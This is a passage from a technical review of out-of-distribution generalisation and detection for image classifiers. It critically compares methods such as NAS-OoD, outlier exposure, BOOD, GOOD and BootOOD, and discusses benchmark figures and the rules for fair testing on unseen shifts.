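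The abstract describes a generator that maximises losses "computed by different neural architectures". These architectures share weights inside one supernet rather than being trained independently. The supernet averages its candidate operations on each edge, makes one prediction and has one loss, so $M$ is 1 in the general formula for a loss-maximising generator. The mixture of operations changes as the search proceeds, so the generator's objective changes too. But all the mixtures use the same filters, so they probably share many errors.

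### Results on animals and vehicles

The main test uses NICO, a dataset of photographs of ten classes of animals and nine of vehicles in contexts such as grass, snow and water. The test contexts do not appear in training. The table compares NAS-OoD with three searches that use no generator. DARTS uses the softmax over operations described above, SNAS learns a probability distribution over architectures, and ISTA-NAS keeps only a few connections active at each update. *DecAug* (2020), an earlier method by some of the same researchers, trains a fixed ResNet-18 to separate an object's features from those of its context.

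| Method | Animals | Vehicles | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ordinary training | 75.87% | 74.52% | 75.19% |
| Random architectures | 80.92% | 76.43% | 78.68% |
| DARTS | 83.67% | 75.55% | 79.61% |
| DecAug | 85.23% | 80.12% | 82.67% |
| SNAS | 85.96% | 80.04% | 83.00% |
| ISTA-NAS | 86.70% | 80.56% | 83.63% |
| NAS-OoD without the cycle loss | 86.88% | 80.85% | 83.86% |
| NAS-OoD | 88.72% | 81.59% | 85.16% |

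NAS-OoD beats the ordinary ResNet-18 by 10.0 points, but ISTA-NAS gains 8.4 of those points without a generator. On this comparison the generator explains about 1.5 points, and only 0.2 without the cycle loss. Random architectures already gain 3.5 points, so some of the improvement has nothing to do with the search either. (In the text, Bai and colleagues give lower figures for random architectures, 79.45% and 75.70%.)

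ISTA-NAS may be too demanding a control. NAS-OoD beats DARTS, which uses the same softmax, by 5.6 points. However, ISTA-NAS and DARTS differ by 4.0 points though neither uses a generator, so the choice of search procedure can matter as much as the generator. Running NAS-OoD's own search on held-out real images instead of generated ones would isolate the generator's effect, but Bai and colleagues report no such run. They average the NICO results over three runs but give no spread, so a gap of 1.5 points is hard to interpret.

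The ResNet-18 row is a poor control for another reason. Its figures, like those of several other baselines, are identical to those in *DecAug*. The *DecAug* experiments trained ResNet-18 from scratch for 500 epochs with stochastic gradient descent. Bai and colleagues say they trained all methods for 300 epochs on NICO, and they list Adam as the optimiser. They do not explain whether or how they pretrained the searched network. The 10-point gap therefore reflects differences in training as well as architecture.

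The searched networks may also be better image classifiers in general. On the ordinary CIFAR-10 test, which has no distribution shift, NAS-OoD reached 95.28% accuracy, compared with a published 93.02% for ResNet-18, with fewer than a third as many weights. On the NICO vehicles, RandAugment, which applies randomly chosen standard alterations to the training images, reached 77.84%. Its gain over ordinary training was nearly half of NAS-OoD's, and it used no generator or architecture search.

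### Results on styles and fingerprints

PACS contains pictures of seven classes in four styles: photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches. Bai and colleagues train on three styles and test on the fourth, then average the accuracy over the four choices of test style. NAS-OoD averages 84.23%, compared with 79.05% for ResNet-18 with ordinary training and 82.39% for DecAug. L2A-OT is the most useful comparison because it also generates new domains but keeps the ResNet-18 architecture. It reached 82.80%, so searching for an architecture as well seems to add about 1.4 points at most.

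The paper's text gives NAS-OoD's PACS average as 83.89%. That figure matches an appendix table in which accuracy is 82.42% instead of 83.74% on art paintings and 96.17% instead of 96.23% on photographs. Each average is correct for its own row, so the two may come from different runs. NAS-OoD leads L2A-OT by 1.1 points with the lower average.

The PACS experiments do not include a plain architecture search as a control. The appendix compares NAS-OoD only with searches that add a penalty for relying on features that are unstable across domains. These reached 78.93% or 81.63% accuracy, depending on the penalty. On NICO, adding either penalty lowered the accuracy of all three search methods by 1.3 to 11.9 points, so a plain search might well have beaten the penalised searches on PACS too.

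Pretraining affects accuracy on PACS far more than the choice of method does. The baselines in the main comparison started from ImageNet weights. When Bai and colleagues trained everything from scratch, accuracy fell to 42.56% for ResNet-18, 50.96% for DecAug and 53.80% for NAS-OoD. NAS-OoD's fall of 30 points suggests that the searched network also had some pretraining in the main comparison, although they do not describe it. The comparison from scratch is cleaner because no method uses pretraining, and NAS-OoD still leads DecAug by 2.8 points.

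The largest claim concerns a private set of fingerprints from three kinds of phone sensor. NAS-OoD reached 98.77% accuracy and the best baseline 95.83%, a reduction in error rate of about 70%. This comparison calls for caution because every baseline accuracy on this set is a multiple of 1/96, and 96 was the batch size. If Bai and colleagues scored the baselines on only 96 images per sensor, NAS-OoD's lead is about three images per sensor. NAS-OoD's own accuracies are not multiples of 1/96, so they seem to come from a different number of images.

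Bai and colleagues also took architectures found on the other datasets and fine-tuned them on fingerprints. The four from PACS reached 97.68% to 98.40% accuracy, making them almost as accurate as the architecture found on fingerprints. The one from the NICO vehicles reached 90.73%, below the 93.05% of an ordinary ResNet-18. So not every search finds a generally robust design. Bai and colleagues suggest that architectures with more weights may generalise better, but the ones found on fingerprints have the fewest weights and the best accuracy.

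The searches favoured similar operations. The architectures found by NAS-OoD had more large filters, dilated convolutions and skip connections than random architectures did. Bai and colleagues suggest that a wider view of the image helps a network learn an object's shape instead of its colour or texture, but they did not test this explanation directly.

### One target or many

None of the experiments tests whether several target architectures work better than one. Such a test would change only the target and keep the generator's design, its two constraints and the search procedure the same. One generator would train against a single fixed architecture, another against the supernet, and a third against several networks with separate weights. Each would then supply the images for a search. If all three searches led to equally good classifiers, the variety of targets would be unnecessary.

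A further run could train the final classifier's weights on the generated images. This would be closer to the combined method and could show whether the images are more useful for choosing an architecture or for training one. Bai and colleagues also did not include a run without the label loss, so it is unclear how much the checker contributes.

### Later work

No one seems to have published an independent replication of NAS-OoD. Bai's thesis, *Towards Robust Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024), reprints the method with the same results, including both PACS averages, and suggests vision transformers as a future search space. Several of the same researchers also worked on *OoD-Bench* (2021), which found that no method for OOD generalisation consistently beat ordinary training on both kinds of shift it tested.

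Two of the NAS-OoD researchers later took part in a search with no generator. Wu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *G-NAS*, search for part of an object detector, a network that finds and names objects in road scenes. The detector trains only on sunny days and then has to work in fog, in rain and at night. They update the weights and the architecture together on real images, with an extra term in the loss:

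$$\mathcal{L}_g = \tfrac{1}{2}\|\hat y_1\|^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\|\hat y_2\|^2$$

where $\hat y_1$ holds the outputs that name the objects and $\hat y_2$ those that locate them. The term is meant to stop the detector from relying on a few easy features, such as white patches that it mistakes for cars. The supporting theorem assumes an infinitely wide network. Wu and colleagues report better detection than earlier methods, but they do not compare the term with a loss-maximising generator in their description of the method.

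Other researchers have applied architecture search under distribution shift to graphs, which are data made of linked points (nodes), such as the atoms in a molecule. *Graph Neural Architecture Search Under Distribution Shifts* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2022) presents a method that chooses a separate architecture for each graph instead of one for all. *Data-Augmented Curriculum Graph Neural Architecture Search under Distribution Shifts* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) adds a generator whose graphs do serve as training data, and weights each example based on uncertainty. This is closer to training on generated examples than NAS-OoD is, although the paper describes the generator as guided by embeddings, not by a loss it tries to raise. *NodeNAS* (Wang, Shao and colleagues) searches for architectures specific to single nodes, for cases with few training graphs or only one.

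Later benchmarks support the premise that architecture matters under shift. *Robust NAS under adversarial training* (2024) covers 6,466 architectures trained on adversarial examples and reports clear differences in their accuracy on corrupted images. In *Vision Transformer Neural Architecture Search for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2025), Ho, Vo and colleagues tested 3,000 transformers from three supernets on eight shifted versions of ImageNet. Within a supernet, the accuracy gap between the best and worst architectures averaged about 1.4 points on unshifted images and 3.8 points under shift, and reached 11.85 points on one kind of shift. The transformers kept their supernet weights, so some of these differences may reflect how well the supernet trained each part.

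Ho and colleagues found that accuracy on ordinary images did not predict accuracy under shift very well, and that the best architectures of each size on ordinary images were generally not the best on shifted ones. This is a reason to search on something other than held-out training images, as NAS-OoD does. Scores that rank architectures without training them did not solve the problem. The best predictor of accuracy under shift was the number of weights, with a Kendall rank correlation of 0.36, which means that the larger of two networks is also more accurate under shift about 68% of the time.

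Width seemed to matter more than depth. Ho and colleagues widened a standard transformer's internal representation from 768 numbers to 840, and accuracy on ImageNet-R rose from 41.58% to 48.28%. A much larger standard transformer, with three times as many weights as the widened one, reached only 44.33%. (They list exactly 48.28% for a widened version of a different transformer too, so one of the figures may be a copying error.)

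Researchers could use the same benchmark to test the idea behind NAS-OoD. They could train a loss-maximising generator, rank the 3,000 transformers by their accuracy on its images, and check whether this ranking predicts accuracy under the eight shifts better than the number of weights does. ImageNet-D, one of the eight sets, gives a reason for doubt. It contains only the most difficult of the images its makers generated with a diffusion model. Accuracy on it varied by 8 to 10 points within each supernet, but the training-free scores consistently failed to predict which architectures would do well. If architectures rank differently on difficult generated images than under natural shifts, a search that relies on such images could choose the wrong design.

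## Outlier exposure and other sources of training outliers

Training outliers can be collected instead of generated. Engineers who want a classifier of dogs, cats and horses to flag trucks can download photographs of other things and use them as training outliers. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, found that this works well, even for detecting outliers quite unlike the ones in training. A method that generates outliers therefore has to work better than training on downloaded images.

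### The same penalty on real images

Outlier exposure usually starts from a trained classifier and fine-tunes it on the objective

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_{\text{in}}}\big[-\log p_y(x)\big] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{x'\sim P_{\text{OE}}}\big[H(U, p(x'))\big]$$

where $P_{\text{OE}}$ is the auxiliary set of outliers and $H(U, p)$ is the cross-entropy between the uniform distribution and the prediction. Hendrycks and colleagues credit this penalty to Lee and colleagues, whose confidence loss uses the KL divergence instead. The two differ by a constant:

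$$H(U, p) = \mathrm{KL}(U \,\|\, p) + \log K$$

For the prediction (0.98, 0.01, 0.01), the cross-entropy is 3.08 and the divergence is 1.98. The difference is $\log 3$, or about 1.10, for every prediction, so it doesn't affect the gradient. With equal weights, the two objectives therefore train a network identically, and the methods differ only in where their outliers come from.

For small-image classifiers, Hendrycks and colleagues took outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of web pictures, after removing those also in the CIFAR sets. For larger photographs they used ImageNet classes outside the standard thousand, and for text they used sentences from Wikipedia. They chose $\lambda$ (0.5 for images and 1 for text) with separate validation outliers, whereas Lee and colleagues had tuned on images from the test outliers. The table gives AUROC averaged over several outlier sets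 that the networks had not trained on.

| Known data | Softmax baseline | With outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 98.0% | 100.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 89.3% | 97.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 73.1% | 87.9% |
| TinyImageNet | 64.9% | 92.2% |
| Places365 (scenes) | 66.5% | 90.6% |
| 20 Newsgroups (forum posts) | 82.7% | 97.7% |
| TREC (questions) | 82.1% | 99.3% |
| SST (film reviews) | 61.6% | 89.3% |

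The training outliers did not have to look like the test outliers. When the house-number classifier was trained with web photographs as outliers, its AUROC for distinguishing house numbers from small icons such as emojis rose from 96.4% to 99.8%.

Outlier exposure also works for models that aren't classifiers. PixelCNN++, a network that estimates how probable an image is, assigned higher probabilities to images of house numbers than to the CIFAR-10 photographs it had trained on, so its AUROC against house numbers was 15.8%. Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned it to assign lower probabilities to outliers than to CIFAR-10 images, and the AUROC rose to 75.8%.

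### Real outliers and a GAN's outliers

Hendrycks and colleagues also trained a network with the GAN of Lee and colleagues. They used the published code at its default settings, trained one network for all the test sets, and then fine-tuned it on real outliers. In the table below, a false alarm is an in-distribution image that the detector flags when its threshold is low enough to catch 95% of outliers. This reverses the definition of FPR95 used elsewhere, so the two measures are not comparable.

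| Measure | Softmax baseline | GAN outliers | GAN outliers, then real ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, AUROC | 88.1% | 89.6% | 97.2% |
| CIFAR-10, false alarms | 32.3% | 37.3% | 11.8% |
| CIFAR-100, AUROC | 67.2% | 69.3% | 77.9% |
| CIFAR-100, false alarms | 66.6% | 66.2% | 49.0% |

The GAN raised AUROC by about two points, and real outliers added about eight more. The table has no column for real outliers alone, so the GAN may have contributed to the final figures. It probably contributed little on CIFAR-10, since the network in the earlier table reached 97.8% without a GAN.

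This is strong evidence against the GAN of Lee and colleagues, but weaker evidence against generated outliers in general. Their generator is trained to produce images on which the classifier is already unsure, and Hendrycks and colleagues did not test one that maximises the loss. A GAN trained on CIFAR-10 also learns from only ten kinds of object, while the web pictures show a far wider range. A modern diffusion model is trained on a very wide range of images, which removes much of this disadvantage.

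### Variety and difficulty

The choice of real outliers matters too. A CIFAR-100 classifier hardly improved when it was trained with CIFAR-10 images as outliers. Hendrycks and colleagues then trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with outliers from 10, 30 and 50 of the CIFAR-100 classes. The area under the precision-recall curve, which is high when the detector finds most outliers with few false alarms, was 78.5%, 85.1% and 85.3% respectively, so adding classes helped up to about 30. The number of images mattered less, since 50,000 of the web pictures worked almost as well as the much larger sample.

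Training on outliers that are too easy to recognise helps little. When Hendrycks and colleagues added noise to training images to make outliers, the classifier quickly learned to recognise the noise but got no better at detecting other outliers. Text classifiers could similarly rely on superficial differences between the Wikipedia outliers and their own training data, and they did considerably better after preprocessing made the two more similar.

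Giving more weight to the hardest outliers improved detection of the most difficult test images but slightly worsened detection of noise and similar inputs. A loss-maximising generator could have the same drawback, because it concentrates on hard cases by design.

### Making real outliers harder

Some methods start from real outliers and search for harder ones. Before each pass through the training data, ATOM draws a random pool of images from a large auxiliary collection, scores them with the current detector, and keeps those that look most like in-distribution data. It can skip the very hardest, which is sensible because images that the detector cannot distinguish from in-distribution data may well be in-distribution. ATOM puts the selected images in a reject class and alters them slightly, as adversarial training does, to make them harder still.

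Mining can only find images that are already in the collection. Two methods from 2023 transform the outliers instead, using a min-max objective. *Learning to Augment Distributions for Out-of-Distribution Detection* considers every distribution within a limited Wasserstein distance of the auxiliary outliers and trains on the worst one. With the uniform penalty, such an objective can take the form

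$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{P_{\text{in}}}\big[-\log p_y(x)\big] + \lambda \max_{Q:\, D(Q, P_{\text{OE}}) \le \rho} \mathbb{E}_{x'\sim Q}\big[H(U, p(x'))\big]$$

This resembles Volpi and colleagues' problem for labelled images, except that the search starts from outliers and the training target is a uniform distribution over the classes. With an animal classifier, the search may alter a picture of a truck until the classifier confidently classifies it as a horse. The classifier is then trained to give every class equal probability for that picture. The risk of a false label is lower than with labelled examples, because a slightly altered picture of a truck still doesn't show an animal.

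*Out-of-distribution Detection with Implicit Outlier Transformation* alters the outlier images indirectly, by changing the network's weights, so it never has to produce the altered images. For example, a unit that multiplies its input by a weight of 2 turns an input of 3 into an output of 6. Raising the weight to 2.2 gives 6.6, and so does raising the input to 3.3. The method searches for a small change to the weights that makes the network worse at recognising the outliers, then trains the network to recognise them despite that change.

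Like Sricharan and Srivastava's generator, both methods search for inputs that the current model gets confidently wrong. But they start from real images and stay close to them, so they are much less likely to produce images that look like static. Neither method trains a separate generator or needs several target models.

### Outliers in feature space

A network's features have far fewer dimensions than its input images, which makes it easier to place an outlier at a chosen distance from the data. VOS and NPOS both create outliers in feature space, but NPOS does not assume that each class's features follow a Gaussian distribution. NPOS's results vary widely between test sets. For a CIFAR-100 network, Liao and colleagues report an FPR95 of 11.1% on house numbers and 79.1% on Places365. On ImageNet-100, its FPR95 was 9.0% on Textures, a set of close-up patterns, but 59.7% on scenes, which is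 worse than the softmax baseline's 47.1%.

Virtual outliers seem to help less when the test outliers resemble the known classes. *BootOOD* tests detectors trained on CIFAR-10, using CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet as the outliers. Two virtual-outlier methods, VOS and NPOS, had AUROCs of 86.7% and 87.3%, slightly below the softmax baseline's 87.7%.

BOOD, the method of Liao and colleagues, pushes features across a class boundary and turns them into images. To make this possible, it first trains an image encoder so that the features of a dog photograph lie close to the representation of the word "dog" in CLIP, a model that relates pictures to text. A diffusion model can then use a feature in place of a word in its prompt. Each step of the push changes the feature $z$ of a training image with label $y$ as follows:

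$$z \leftarrow z + \alpha\, \mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_z\, \ell(f(z), y)\big)$$

The step size $\alpha$ is 0.015. The program allows up to 100 steps, keeps the 5% of features that cross the boundary soonest, and takes two more steps past it. Liao and colleagues generated 1,000 images per class this way.

BOOD's steps raise the loss but stop just past the boundary between two classes, so BOOD mostly produces inputs on which the classifier is unsure. When the animal classifier's answer first changes from dog to cat, its prediction might be (0.48, 0.50, 0.02). The loss for "dog" is then 0.73, compared with 4.6 for a confident mistake. Detection got worse with more than two extra steps, which Liao and colleagues warn can carry the feature into the region of another known class.

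Detection depends on both the choice of starting features and the push across the boundary. With randomly chosen starting features, FPR95 on CIFAR-100 rose from 10.7% to 44.3%. When Liao and colleagues generated images from the selected features without pushing them, FPR95 was 99.6% and AUROC was 7.8%, far below the 50% expected from guessing. These images presumably showed ordinary members of the known classes, so training on them as outliers made the detector flag the wrong inputs.

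BOOD's large advantage over DreamOOD on CIFAR-100 mostly disappears on ImageNet-100, where BOOD still accepted 51.9% of the outliers from Textures. Liao and colleagues expect worse results on images that differ greatly from the diffusion model's training data. The whole procedure took about 16.7 hours, including 0.1 hours to find the features and 7.5 hours to generate the images.

### Steering the diffusion model

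Gao and colleagues object that a small change to a feature can cause a large and unpredictable change in the image. The picture may lose all connection with the class it started from, or remain an ordinary example of it. Their method, GOOD, guides the image itself while the diffusion model is making it. (A certified detector has the same name.) It works as follows:

1. The program starts with random noise and a prompt that names a known class, such as "hen".
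2. The diffusion model removes some noise and estimates what the finished image will look like.
3. A classifier trained on the known classes computes an OOD score for this estimate.
4. The program shifts the image in the direction that raises the score, then returns to the second step until the image is finished.

The score for 12,500 of the images is the energy, $E(x) = -\log \sum_k e^{f_k(x)}$, which is high when all the logits are low. The score for another 10,500 is the distance from the image's features to their $k$-th nearest neighbour among the training images' features.

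Neither score specifically steers generation towards confident mistakes. If the classifier confidently calls a truck a horse, the logit for "horse" is usually large and the energy is low, so energy guidance moves away from such an image. High energy is not quite the same as uncertainty. For example, logits of (5, 4, 3) and (2, 1, 0) both give a confidence of 67%, but their energies are −5.41 and −2.41. Energy guidance therefore moves towards images with the second set of logits, where the classifier has weaker evidence for every class. The feature distance does not depend on the prediction, so guidance based on it may produce a confident mistake, but only by chance.

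GOOD and BOOD train the final detector with the same kind of loss, which differs from the penalty in outlier exposure. A small network $\psi$ turns the energy into a score, and training treats the known images and the outliers as two classes:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{OOD}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}\left[-\log \frac{e^{\psi(E(x))}}{1+e^{\psi(E(x))}}\right] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{out}}\left[-\log \frac{1}{1+e^{\psi(E(x))}}\right]$$

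This loss depends on the overall size of the logits and does not require the classes to be equally likely. Ordinary cross-entropy on the known images keeps the classifier accurate.

On ImageNet-100, Gao and colleagues report an FPR95 of 17.7%, half of BOOD's. Their further experiments show that most of this improvement comes from how they score test images. The table includes NCIS, another recent method that synthesises outliers.

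| Method on ImageNet-100 | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Energy score, no outliers | 48.7% | 89.5% |
| BOOD | 35.4% | 92.4% |
| NCIS | 33.9% | 93.3% |
| GOOD, feature guidance only, energy score | 32.9% | 92.0% |
| GOOD, energy guidance only, energy score | 32.2% | 92.3% |
| GOOD, both kinds of guidance, energy score | 30.8% | 92.8% |
| GOOD, both kinds of guidance, combined score | 17.7% | 96.3% |

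With the energy score, GOOD's FPR95 is 4.6 points lower than BOOD's, but its AUROC is slightly lower than NCIS's. The combined score adds the feature distance, weighted by how much the test set as a whole differs from held-out in-distribution images. A deployed detector receives inputs one at a time, so this difference is not available in advance. The detector could estimate it from recent inputs, but the estimate would be poor if outliers were rare.

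On CIFAR-100, GOOD reached an FPR95 of 19.5% and an AUROC of 94.7% with a small diffusion model. With a larger model, the figures were 25.7% and 93.3%, perhaps because its images had to be shrunk much more to fit the classifier. Gao and colleagues leave BOOD out of their table of these results, although its published figures of 10.7% and 97.4% are better. The two papers' classifiers also performed differently without outliers, with an FPR95 of 48.3% in one and 80.2% for the softmax baseline in the other, so comparing the figures does not show which set of images is more useful.

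### Outliers made from the known classes

BootOOD uses neither downloaded images nor a diffusion model. It makes outliers by mixing the features of two training images from different classes:

$$h_{\text{ood}} = \lambda h_i + (1-\lambda) h_j, \qquad y_i \ne y_j$$

The method relies on neural collapse, a pattern that appears late in training. The features of each class gather tightly around their mean, and the class means spread out evenly at about the same distance $m$ from a common centre. A mixture of two means lies closer to that centre. For $C$ classes, its squared distance is

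$$m^2\left[1 - 2\lambda(1-\lambda)\left(1 + \frac{1}{C-1}\right)\right]$$

With three classes and an equal mixture, this is $0.25\,m^2$, so the mixture lies at half the usual distance. With ten classes, it lies at about two thirds. An extra output layer learns to sort the mixtures into several shells inside the usual distance, while another term pulls each mixture to the radius of its shell. Engineers discard this layer after training and use a standard detection score, such as softmax confidence or the length of the feature vector. (In the pseudocode, the program first rescales every mixture to length one, which would remove much of the difference in distance, so the implementation may differ from this description.)

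BootOOD does not use the classifier's loss to choose its outliers. An equal mixture of dog and cat features probably leaves the classifier unsure between the two, so BootOOD is closer to the cooperative methods than to the loss-maximising ones.

Outlier exposure, which trains on real outliers, still gave better detection than BootOOD when CIFAR-10 supplied the known classes. With CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet as the unknown data, it reached an AUROC of 94.1% and an FPR95 of 19.7%, compared with 92.4% and 31.3% for BootOOD. Accuracy on the known classes was 95.1% for BootOOD, 94.2% for outlier exposure and 95.2% for ordinary training. When CIFAR-100 supplied the known classes, BootOOD reached an AUROC of 83.1% and, according to the paper, outperformed the methods that use real outliers.

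These results depend heavily on the detection score. The 92.4% was obtained with feature length, which gave only 43.1% on CIFAR-100. With softmax confidence, BootOOD's AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 89.2%, and its FPR95 was 62.3%, worse than the 53.5% of an ordinary network. The score for each dataset was chosen using validation images from the known classes. These images cannot directly show how well a score separates outliers, so it is unclear how to choose a score for a new dataset.

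### A reject class for apple leaves

Engineers who have real outliers can also put them in a reject class instead of training the classifier to give every class equal probability on them. Hendrycks and colleagues found that detectors with a reject class performed worse than ordinary classifiers with outlier exposure. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (Shah, 2026) reports the opposite for a network that classifies photographs of apple leaves as healthy or as having one of four diseases.

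Shah fine-tuned a ResNet-18 on about 8,500 leaf images, with 1,600 photographs from ImageNet-O as the training outliers. ImageNet-O contains objects that ImageNet classifiers tend to mislabel with high confidence. The test outliers were cars, textures and flowers. Accuracy below is the average over the five leaf classes.

| Method | Accuracy | AUROC, cars | AUROC, textures | AUROC, flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
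| Softmax baseline | 93.4% | 48.2% | 77.5% | 41.5% |
| Separate yes-or-no output for each class | 94.2% | 75.1% | 84.4% | 79.4% |
| Outlier exposure | 93.6% | 87.3% | 93.3% | 82.6% |
| Fine-tuning on the energy | 92.3% | 93.8% | 94.2% | 95.2% |
| Reject class | 94.4% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.9% |

The reject class's lead over outlier exposure and energy fine-tuning calls for caution because the networks differed in other ways. The network with a reject class started from general ImageNet weights and used yes-or-no outputs, while the other two started from the finished leaf classifier. Yes-or-no outputs alone nearly doubled AUROC on flowers, so they may explain part of the lead. Shah gives a weaker reason for caution, treating the reject class as an approximate upper bound because it requires labelled outliers from the start of training, but the other two methods used the same 1,600 outliers.

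The task may also suit a reject class unusually well, because a reject class depends on training outliers that resemble the ones that appear later. A network trained to recognise apple leaves probably represents cars and flowers as more similar to other ImageNet photographs than to leaves. Shah did not test apple leaves with an unknown disease, which would be harder.

Outlier exposure was also sensitive to its settings. With a high learning rate and a large $\lambda$, the network's predictions became more uniform even on the leaves themselves. Hendrycks and colleagues found that training with outliers from the start could work better than fine-tuning, but Shah could not get this to converge on the smaller leaf dataset.

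### Why one image cannot have both jobs

Shah measured accuracy on ordinary leaves, where outlier training did little harm. Liao and colleagues and Gao and colleagues likewise report accuracy only on images like those in training. A classifier can stay accurate on such images and still become less accurate under covariate shift. Li and colleagues measured such a drop, of more than 10%, for outlier exposure on CIFAR-10.

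One likely cause is that outlier sets contain pictures of the training classes that look unlike the labelled examples. Hendrycks and colleagues removed the CIFAR images from their web pictures, but they do not describe removing other pictures of dogs or ships. A few ordinary dog photographs with a uniform target do little harm because thousands of labelled ones outweigh them, but drawings of dogs do more harm because the labelled data contain no such drawings.

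Generated outliers carry the same risk. GOOD starts from the name of a known class, and Gao and colleagues describe outliers that still look like hens but have a distorted comb, feathers or claws. Larger steps also change the style of the picture. Gao and colleagues want this variety because they think a detector should flag changes of style. An engineer who wants the classifier to recognise a drawing of a hen needs a detector that accepts such changes.

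Suppose a training program tries to satisfy both aims by giving a drawing of a dog the label "dog" and also the uniform target, with weight $\lambda$. For this image, the combined loss is lowest when

$$p_{\text{dog}} = \frac{1 + \lambda/K}{1 + \lambda}, \qquad p_{\text{cat}} = p_{\text{horse}} = \frac{\lambda/K}{1 + \lambda}$$

With three classes and $\lambda = 0.5$, the prediction is (0.78, 0.11, 0.11). "Dog" is still the most likely class, but the confidence is lower than for an ordinary photograph. A detector that accepts only predictions above 0.9 rejects the drawing, but one with a threshold of 0.7 accepts it. The classifier therefore learns a compromise between the two targets. A reject class leads to a similar compromise between "dog" and "none of the known classes".

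The energy-based loss of BOOD and GOOD avoids part of this conflict. Logits of (9, 7, 7) and (2, 0, 0) both give "dog" a probability of 79%, but the second set has much higher energy. A network could therefore learn to label a drawing "dog" and also to mark it as unfamiliar. BOOD's failed experiment suggests that a network can learn to classify images without learning to detect unfamiliar ones, since the network with an AUROC of 7.8% still classified 76.5% of ordinary images correctly. But the system must still either use the label or reject the image, and if it rejects every unfamiliar image, it will reject the drawing even when the classifier labels it correctly.

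Outliers can be harder to detect when they share features with the training classes. Li and colleagues trained a network on the airplanes, cats and trucks of CIFAR-10 and tested whether a detector based on feature distance could flag dogs. AUROC was 53.7%, barely above chance, because the features of dogs largely overlapped with those of cats. Training on dogs as outliers would have to either teach the network new features that separate dogs from cats or make it less confident about cats as well.

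SCONE, which Shah describes but did not test, uses a margin on the energy to try to keep the detector from rejecting images of known classes under covariate shift. It trains on an unlabelled mixture of ordinary images, these shifted images and true outliers. Shah could not make suitable shifted leaf images, because alterations stronger than those already used in training made the plants unrecognisable.

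A combined method would have to sort the generated images by what they show before assigning each a target. The models' losses cannot be used for this sorting. For example, a drawing of a dog and a photograph of a truck may both receive the prediction (0.01, 0.01, 0.98), which is equally far from uniform in both cases, although the drawing needs the label "dog" and the photograph should be rejected.

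## Tests on shifts not used in training

Most of the gains described so far come from the papers that introduced the methods, and these papers rarely use the same networks, settings and test sets. Independent comparisons on common benchmarks are more reliable, but they also have to keep the test shifts from influencing the choice of model, because those shifts would then no longer be unseen.

### Rules for a fair test

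Suppose engineers train the animal classifier with a loss-maximising generator and want to know how well it handles drawings. If they try 20 penalty weights and keep the one with the best accuracy on drawings, that accuracy overstates how well the classifier would handle a shift they had no examples of, because the drawings helped to choose the model. In a fair test, engineers fix every setting, including the learning rate, the stopping point and the generator's penalty, without using labels from the test domain or images from the test outliers. If a detector trains on outliers, the training outliers must also belong to different classes from the test outliers. Otherwise, the detector only has to recognise objects it has already seen.

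Lee and colleagues did not follow these rules when they tested their GAN. They used 1,000 images from each outlier set to tune $\beta$, the batch size and the learning rate, and then reported the best test result for each method. They searched 21 values of $\beta$, two batch sizes and three learning rates, for a total of 126 combinations. A search this large can produce an apparent gain by chance. If all 126 settings were equally good and their measured AUROCs varied independently with a standard deviation of one point, the best would on average look about 2.6 points better than it is. Ordinary training has no $\beta$, so it has only six combinations, and the best of them would look about 1.3 points too good. Chance alone would then favour the new method by about 1.3 points.

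Many of the gains Lee and colleagues report are far larger than that. But their search also favours settings that suit the particular outliers in the test, and this benefit may not carry over to other outliers.

Overlap between training and test outliers is easy to miss. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) revised a public benchmark for detectors partly because the training outliers in its first version shared classes with the test outliers. In the new version, the training, validation and test outliers all come from different classes. To collect training outliers for CIFAR networks, the researchers took the 800 ImageNet classes not in TinyImageNet and removed 203 related to CIFAR classes. They also excluded two sets of resized images because obvious artefacts made the outliers trivial to detect.

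For the CIFAR networks, the validation outliers and some of the test outliers still come from the same source. The validation outliers are drawn from 20 TinyImageNet classes, and these test outliers from other TinyImageNet classes. The objects differ, but the validation outliers may still contain some information about the test outliers.

### Classifiers under covariate shift

In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) used their testbed, DomainBed, to compare ordinary training with eight specialised methods on seven image datasets, each containing several domains. They hid one domain at a time, trained on the others and measured accuracy on the hidden one. They tried 20 random choices of settings for each method and hidden domain, and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

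They also compared three ways of choosing among the 20 settings. The table gives average accuracy over the seven datasets.

| Images used to choose the settings | Ordinary training | Best specialised method |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out images from the training domains | 67.0% | 67.2% |
| Each training domain in turn, left out of training | 63.8% | 64.7% |
| Images from the test domain | 68.9% | 69.4% |

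No specialised method beat ordinary training by as much as one point. On PACS, ordinary training reached 85.7%, compared with 84.5% for the best earlier result the researchers list. They attribute the higher score to a larger network (ResNet-50), strong data augmentation and careful tuning. The 85.7% is also slightly above the 84.2% of NAS-OoD, whose baselines used the smaller ResNet-18.

The way settings are chosen can distort a comparison, as results on one of the datasets show. This dataset contains coloured digits, and the link between colour and label changes between domains. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which looks for features that support the same classifier in every training domain, scored 51.8% with settings chosen on the training domains and 70.2% with settings chosen on the test domain. Ordinary training scored 52.0% and 58.5%. A paper that tuned IRM on the test domain and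 ordinary training on the training domains would report a gain of 18 points. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore want researchers to specify how they choose settings as part of any method, and to label results that used the test domain to choose them.

None of the eight methods includes a loss-maximising generator. The closest is group distributionally robust optimisation, which gives more weight to training domains with higher error. It averaged 65.5%, 1.5 points below ordinary training, mostly because it did badly on one dataset. This is only weak evidence about generators, since reweighting existing images cannot produce a new style.

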